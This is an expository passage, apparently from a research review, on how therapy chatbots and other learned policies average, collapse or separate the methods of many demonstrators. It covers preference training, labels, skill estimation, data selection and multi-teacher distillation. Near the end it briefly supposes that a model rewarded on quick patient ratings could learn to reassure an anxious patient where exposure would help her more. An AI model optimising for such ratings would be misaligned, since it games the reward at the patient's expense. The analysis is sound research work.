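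ChatGPT's prompt defined the common factors, instructed it to optimise them and named four kinds of couple therapy to draw on. If those failed, it was to offer support, validation and unconditional positive regard. The readers were therefore happy with single replies from a model whose prompt allowed it to mix schools of therapy. They couldn't tell whether its second reply would follow from its first, and most of them had never been in couple therapy.

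Single replies also can't show whether a patient gets the believable explanation and healthy activity that the contextual model requires. Giotakos (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, argues that AI therapy already uses the common factors and would work better if designers developed them further. But the weakness may be in how chatbots apply specific techniques. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that psychologists scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale made for human therapists and found that it showed a great deal of empathy but didn't consistently adapt CBT techniques to the user.

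### Training on one school

Training on a single school of therapy is the obvious way to avoid an incoherent mix. Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, tried this with acceptance and commitment therapy, a therapy related to CBT that aims to change how people relate to painful thoughts rather than the thoughts themselves. A large language model wrote 100 sessions, and Tahir kept the 50 that scored best for empathy and faithfulness to the therapy.

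Tahir then trained copies of a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3b-Instruct, in two ways. One group learned by imitation, predicting the therapist's replies. The other learned from preferences, using a method that makes a preferred reply more probable relative to a worse one. Some copies also learned to write out their reasoning before replying. Each version held 150 sessions with simulated patients, and a language model scored the transcripts.

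| Training | Faithfulness to the therapy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 26.3 | 5.5 |
| Imitation | 22.1 | 4.7 |
| Imitation, with written reasoning | 24.8 | 5.1 |
| Preferences | 29.5 | 5.8 |

Imitating 50 good examples of the therapy made the model worse at it. Tahir suggests that, with only 1,250 replies to learn from, the model learned the transcripts' surface features rather than the method behind them. Having the model write out its reasoning recovered part of the loss after imitation but made no difference after preference training. Training on a single school of therapy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow that school's method, at least when the model is small and the data limited.

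The scores may not measure the method very precisely. Ratings of empathy and faithfulness were strongly correlated (about 0.85), so the judge may have been rewarding a generally pleasant manner. The judge was also a version of the model that had written the training sessions. This might have raised the trained copies' scores, but it can't explain why the copies trained by imitation scored below the original.

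### Five schools and a sixth without rules

*PsychEval* instead covers several schools of therapy and keeps them labelled. It draws on 369 case reports published in Chinese psychology journals: 148 on CBT, 50 each on psychoanalytic, humanistic and postmodern therapy, 43 on behavioural therapy and 28 on integrative therapy. The reports contain only fragments of dialogue, so GPT-5 turned each one into a course of six to ten sessions.

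GPT-5 worked from a plan for the whole case, with a rationale for every session. Before each reply, it assessed the client's state and the relationship, then chose a skill and a tone. After each session, it wrote a summary and revised the plan for the next one. The resulting data include a reason for each step, which ordinary transcripts lack. But GPT-5 filled in details that the reports left out, so the reasons may not be the ones the therapists had.

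*PsychEval* has a separate list of skills for each of the five schools, 4,577 in all, with notes on when to use many of them. It also has scales for scoring how faithful a session is to its school, such as a CBT competence scale. The integrative cases have neither a skill list nor a scale of their own. A developer could use *PsychEval* to check whether a model's CBT looks like CBT, but the scales don't directly measure whether its integrative therapy combines techniques for good reasons.

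*PsychEval*'s sessions scored 7.26 for alliance and 9.19 for CBT competence, higher than any of the nine other datasets in the comparison. A language model gave these scores, and GPT-5 wrote the sessions after being given the therapy schools' skills. The paper doesn't report how a counsellor trained on the data performs.

### Why a chatbot isn't the average of its data

A language model trained only to predict text should reproduce the mixture of therapists in its data, but once a session is under way it should tend to stay with one of them. The chatbots that people use have had further training. Developers first train the model to imitate selected answers to instructions. They then collect ratings, often by asking people which of two replies they prefer, and train the model to produce replies that would be rated highly.

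Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of this last step. Let π₀ be the model's probabilities before the training, r the reward for reply y in conversation x, and β how strongly the training pushes the model away from its starting point. Then:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

A model trained on the pool of ten therapists gives the CBT reply 40% of the time and the psychodynamic and person-centred replies 30% each. If 55% of raters prefer the person-centred reply to either of the others, and raters split evenly between the other two, the usual model of such choices gives a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 10, the odds of the person-centred reply rise by a factor of 7.4, so the model gives it 76% of the time. With β at 20, this rises to 96%.

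Preference training has turned a slight preference among raters into a near-uniform habit. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms that people like about equally. After such training, the ideal model uses one of them nearly all the time. Low-temperature sampling would have produced the CBT question, which was the reply most therapists gave. Preference training instead favors whatever raters like, which could be a manner that few of the therapists had.

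The habit should make a chatbot more consistent than a random mixture, but it isn't a treatment plan. Raters who compare two replies side by side can't reward a question that only helps three sessions later. Baldo and colleagues suggest that training on such comparisons may be why models ask so many questions, but they didn't test a model before and after that training, so this remains a guess.

### Where the variety goes

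Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety a model's answers lose at each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish every intermediate version, and drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 kinds of task. They mainly measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

The ordinary assistant kept about a third of the original variety. It had lost 38% by the end of the imitation stage, and it lost another 23% in preference training and 5% in a final round of reinforcement learning. A version built to reason before answering lost 62% in the imitation stage and almost nothing afterwards. All its imitation examples came from two other models, so the range of examples seems to matter as well as the training method. A version trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93%.

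*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) partly supports this account. Imitation can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and data. Preference training tends to reduce variety, partly because annotators favour typical-sounding answers.

Varied wording can hide the loss. Karouzos and colleagues found that the trained models often used a wider vocabulary than the original while giving answers that meant much the same. A patient might therefore get the same kind of reply every time, phrased differently. Some of the narrowing is an improvement, because training removes wrong answers. In mathematics and programming, Karouzos and colleagues could check the answers and so separate this improvement from the loss. That is harder to do for replies to patients.

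A strong default would matter less if a model could drop it on request. Dierking and colleagues tested this with questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers reflecting opposite cultural values, such as putting the individual or the group first. They trained three models to favour one side. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models that learned by imitation chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they became worse at answering from the other side when told to.

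The models rarely refused the instruction. They usually failed because they could no longer tell which answer matched the view they had been asked to take. These experiments used deliberately one-sided training on values, not therapy, so the effect in a commercial chatbot may be much weaker. If it carries over, a chatbot told to work psychodynamically might fail because it can't recognise a psychodynamic reply. Dierking and colleagues found that extra training only on recognising which answer expressed which view restored much of the models' ability to switch sides on request, and the models mostly kept their default view.

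## How can developers keep methods apart or combine them on purpose?

A model can work in a requested school of therapy only if its training has linked the request to that school's replies. The simplest way to create this link is to label every demonstration with the therapist, the school or the level of skill. The developer trains the model to predict each reply from both the situation and the label, then supplies the desired label when the model is in use.

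### Labelling whose method it is

In the obstacle example, squared error pushed the network to steer somewhere between left (−1) and right (+1). If each recording is labeled "left" or "right", the best output is −1 under "left" and +1 under "right". Wrong labels bring back some of the averaging. If one label in ten is wrong, the best output under "left" is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8. A therapist's stated school may be an even less accurate label, since many therapists borrow from other schools.

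Online chess games come with good labels, because the site records every player's rating. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) used these ratings to replace the nine separate Maia networks with a single one, which takes both players' rating bands as input and was trained on 169 million games. Averaged over three groups of players, it predicted 53.3% of human moves, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. Each Maia network specialises in one level, so a fairer comparison picks the best of the three tested networks for each group, which would have given 52.4%. A version of Maia-2 limited to Maia's source data reached 52.7%, so pooling with labels didn't reduce overall accuracy but improved it only slightly.

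The labels had a bigger effect on how predictions changed with skill. Separate networks might predict that players find the right move at one rating, miss it at the next and find it again at the one after. In 27% of positions, Maia-2's predicted probability of the correct move never fell as the rating rose, compared with 1% for the original networks. Tang and colleagues call this coherence, but it describes how predictions vary across players of different strengths, not whether one player's moves follow a plan.

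### Labelling speed and quality

Robot recordings rarely come with ratings, so researchers add labels afterwards. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose robot model trained partly on failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations. Each recording has a label for its length, and human annotators score its quality from 1 to 5 and mark any mistakes. To run the robot, the developers ask the model for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15% of the recordings beat.

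Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding laundry. They ranked the recordings by quality and speed, then trained models with and without labels on the top 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the whole set. As they added worse recordings, performance kept improving with labels but sometimes fell without them. They attribute the drops to averaging between different strategies. But these labels describe how well people folded, not which method they used, so the unlabelled models may simply have learned to fold badly from the worse recordings.

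In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) use labels that a computer can calculate. They sort successful demonstrations into four equal groups, from slowest to fastest, and train on all of them with the group number as a label. On the six operators' recordings of Square, the nut-fitting task, the policy took 194 steps on average with the fastest label and 308 with the slowest. Resampling every demonstration to a typical speed would have removed the choice between fast and slow.

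The policy then makes 300 attempts with the fastest label. The researchers add the successful ones to the data, relabel every recording by the speed it achieved, and train a new policy from scratch. After five rounds, the policy succeeded in 82% of attempts and took 120 steps, fewer than the proficient operator's 151. More attempts without retraining didn't have this effect. When the researchers ran the initial policy 1,800 times with the label for smooth movement, no successful attempt was as smooth as the final policy's median.

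Finer labels leave fewer examples in each group. With more than four groups, the policy became slightly faster but succeeded less often. The method also requires a formula for quality, which is easy to write for speed but hard to write for a well-timed interpretation.

### Setting a teaching style by instruction

A label can also be a written instruction. The developers of LearnLM, Google's version of its Gemini language model for tutoring, concluded that nobody could define ideal tutoring for every classroom, so they left the choice of style to teachers and the companies that build tutoring products. According to *LearnLM* (2024), every training conversation begins with an instruction that describes how the tutor in that conversation teaches. If the instruction is too vague to help predict the tutor's replies, the model learns to ignore it. The developers also asked raters how well sample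 replies followed the conversation's instruction and used the ratings for reinforcement learning, which worked much better than imitation alone.

Education experts who compared role-played lessons preferred LearnLM to the Gemini model it was based on by 13% on the study's scale. They rated the teaching and did not measure learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a classroom trial with 165 pupils in the UK. The researchers told LearnLM to ask Socratic questions, which lead pupils to find their own mistakes. They also gave it the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding, which a transcript alone might leave out.

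Human tutors checked every message from LearnLM before it went out and approved 76% with almost no change. The most common reason for an edit, at 44%, was pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had understood the point or lost patience. An instruction can therefore hold a model to a method when a good teacher would drop it. But an instruction covers the whole conversation, whereas tools that make a model choose a move before each reply don't connect one move to the next.

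### Finding the labels in the data

If the transcripts don't record the therapist's school, a developer can group similar sessions. For the two schools whose therapists explore feelings in 80% and 20% of their replies, an algorithm starts with a guess about each school's habits and uses Bayes' rule to estimate which school each session came from. It then recalculates the habits from those estimates and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Even with the correct percentages, a guess based on one reply would be wrong 20% of the time. A guess based on ten replies would be wrong only about 2% of the time, if each reply depends only on the school. The developer therefore needs long stretches of each therapist's work more than many isolated replies.

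Latent-variable policies and style vectors use neural networks to find such differences, as the style policy did with the demonstrators' routes through the maze. But an algorithm finds whatever difference best predicts the actions. If some patients have panic attacks and others are grieving, the groups may reflect the patients' problems rather than the therapists' schools, so someone who knows the schools has to check whether the groups match them.

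Other methods try to identify skilled actions. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan and colleagues train a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Suppose Anna and Ben supply equal amounts of data, and 90% of Anna's actions are optimal but only 10% of Ben's are. The network should attribute an optimal action to Anna with 90% probability and a suboptimal one with 10%, so its prediction can be used to judge the quality of the action. If only 15% of Anna's actions and 5% of Ben's are optimal, those probabilities become 75% and 47%, which are harder to tell apart. If both people are equally skilled, the prediction gives no information about the quality of an action.

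Tests with six simulated demonstrators fit this pattern. The method's estimates of each demonstrator's share of optimal actions were off by less than half a percentage point on average when the true shares ranged from 10% to 90%, but they were too high for every demonstrator when the shares ranged from 5% to 15%. On a simulated walking task, only 43% of the actions the method marked as optimal were optimal. Letting the learner practise and updating the scores raised this to 92%, but a therapy model would need patients, or convincing simulations of them, to practise on. The tests also suited the method, because the researchers made every demonstrator by mixing the same good policy and the same poor one.

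Pan and colleagues describe several predecessors to their method. VILD (2020) assumes that each demonstrator distorts the best action in their own way, while ILEED (2022) assumes that people choose at random when they go wrong. L2D (2023) learns from a small number of quality ratings and is designed to recognise good work in different styles, so it better suits a field with several good methods. In tests, Pan and colleagues' method needed only one expert answer to tell good actions from bad, but it allows for only one good way to act. With a pool of CBT and psychodynamic therapists, one answer from a CBT supervisor could lead it to mark psychodynamic replies as mistakes.

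### Choosing demonstrations that fit together

A developer can also train only on demonstrations that match, instead of labelling a mixed pool. Therabot's team did this from the start by having everyone write for the same imagined therapist. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency helps when the answers are similar in quality. They took programming answers by many authors on Stack Exchange and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them in its own wording. For another set, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from scratch, which made the content more uniform too.

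| Training answers | Rated correctness | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.70 | 26.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 3.70 | 29.8% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 3.45 | 31.0% |
| Written by a weaker model | 1.70 | 26.4% |

The most uniform answers from GPT-3.5 gave the best results even though they were slightly less correct. The last row shows that consistency can't make up for very poor answers.

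Li and colleagues then trained a ranking model to find consistent answers in a mixed collection of 320,000 examples. A chatbot trained on the 5,000 highest-ranked examples won 5.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, against 3.9% for one trained on the full collection. Ranking helped only marginally when all the answers came from one model. A ranker trained on a weaker model's answers without a quality check tended to pick consistent answers that were wrong or unhelpful. The ranking also depends on wording, layout and how predictable an answer is, so it could select very uniform transcripts from therapists with opposing theories.

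Later work on teaching models to reason suggests that examples must also suit the learner. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that very large teacher models often produced weaker students than a smaller teacher did. One explanation, from *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), is that small differences in style add up over a long solution until the student reaches situations its training never covered. The paper proposes having the teacher write several solutions and selecting among them by how probable they are under the student model.

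Training on answers in a uniform style can have unintended effects. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compared models trained on the same prompts with answers in either a particular style or a neutral one. The styled models answered about 2.3 percentage points more of the test questions, and their rate of stereotyped answers was about 2.1 points higher.

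Selection also discards useful data, because slow recordings still contain information about how to finish the task. Kang and colleagues trained robots to pick cans off a moving conveyor belt. With speed labels and repeated practice, the robot reached 13.0 cans a minute. A robot trained only on the fastest 20% of successful recordings fell from 8.3 to 6.3 cans a minute over the same rounds of practice.

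### Combining specialists

Relying on one source is limiting because no teacher is best in every field, as *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) points out. A developer can train a specialist in each field and then train one student on all of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with two teachers, one for reasoning and multi-step tasks and one for safety and conversation. The student writes a full response, and one teacher, chosen by the type of task, scores every token, so the student never gets conflicting scores from the two teachers on the same response. MA-BC instead keeps a separate policy for each expert and shares data only where the experts agree.

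This approach works only if the developer knows which teacher suits which task. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) assigns prompts to teachers by their known subject, so its results don't show what happens when the assignment is wrong. In therapy, where trials find small differences between schools, it is much less clear which teacher suits which patient.

Even switching teachers within a single demonstration can help if something guides the choice. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) builds each solution one step at a time from several teachers' suggestions, and reports that this produces better reasoning than picking or merging whole solutions. Mathematics is a favourable case for this approach because the final answer is either right or wrong, and whether a step is sound doesn't depend on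 which teacher wrote it.

### Letting results choose the method

With reinforcement learning, a developer doesn't have to decide whose method to copy. The model tries different actions, the developer measures the results, and training makes the more successful actions more probable. A reward for the whole case can also discourage switching between methods. If mixing plans leads to failure, a policy that has a record of its first step gets more reward by finishing the plan it started.

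The choice of measure can change which policy looks better. Kang and colleagues compared their labelled policy with two reinforcement-learning methods that received rewards for quality as well as success. When the goal was smooth movement on Square, one of them succeeded about as often as the labelled policy (79% and 80%), but its movements were 18 times as jerky. When the goal was packing a box quickly, the other method succeeded more often than the labelled policy (61% and 46%) but took longer (6.4 and 4.8 seconds). Which policy is better for packing depends on whether a failure or a delay is worse.

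The tutoring trial measured learning in three ways, all after a pupil had made a mistake and received help.

| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any of the follow-up questions right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

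Human tutors beat a written hint by 26 points on the next attempt but by less than 5 on the next topic. LearnLM's lead over human tutors appears mainly on the next topic, where it plausibly lies between −1.4 and 12.4 points. A developer who rewarded quick corrections would miss most of that lead. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a larger trial of 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, found that Gemini's guided learning feature raised mathematics results by 0.26 standard deviations. The trial tested the feature as a whole, so it doesn't show which teaching style helped.

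Therapy results arrive much more slowly. A patient can rate a reply in seconds, but a course of treatment takes months and produces one final result. Researchers need about 390 patients per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between two methods. A developer may therefore be tempted to reward what is quick to measure, such as patients' ratings of a session. A model could then learn to reassure an anxious patient when exposure would have helped her more.

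### What each option preserves

| Option | Separate schools | Coherence within a case | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or instructions | Yes, if they are accurate and specific | Helped by keeping one label throughout | Can improve if the labels include quality |
| Groups found in the data | Only if the groups match the schools | Helped by keeping one group throughout | No direct effect |
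| Estimates of skill | No, because they assume one best method | No direct effect | Improves if demonstrators differ in skill |
| Selecting consistent data | Keeps one school at most | Improves only if selection considers method as well as wording | Improves unless it discards too much or keeps poor examples |
| Specialist teachers | Yes, if each school has its own cases | Yes, if one teacher covers the whole case | Depends on matching teachers to cases |
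| Rewarding results | Only if that raises the reward | Only if the reward depends on the whole case | Improves on whatever the developer measures |

Developers can also combine these options. The developer of a therapy model could label each session with its school of therapy and the plan for that patient, train one model on all the sessions, and keep the label fixed during each course of treatment. Researchers could then compare schools using the same model, with the same manner and availability, and reward the model for patients' progress months later. With simulated patients, they could change the label at random between sessions to measure how much harm switching does.
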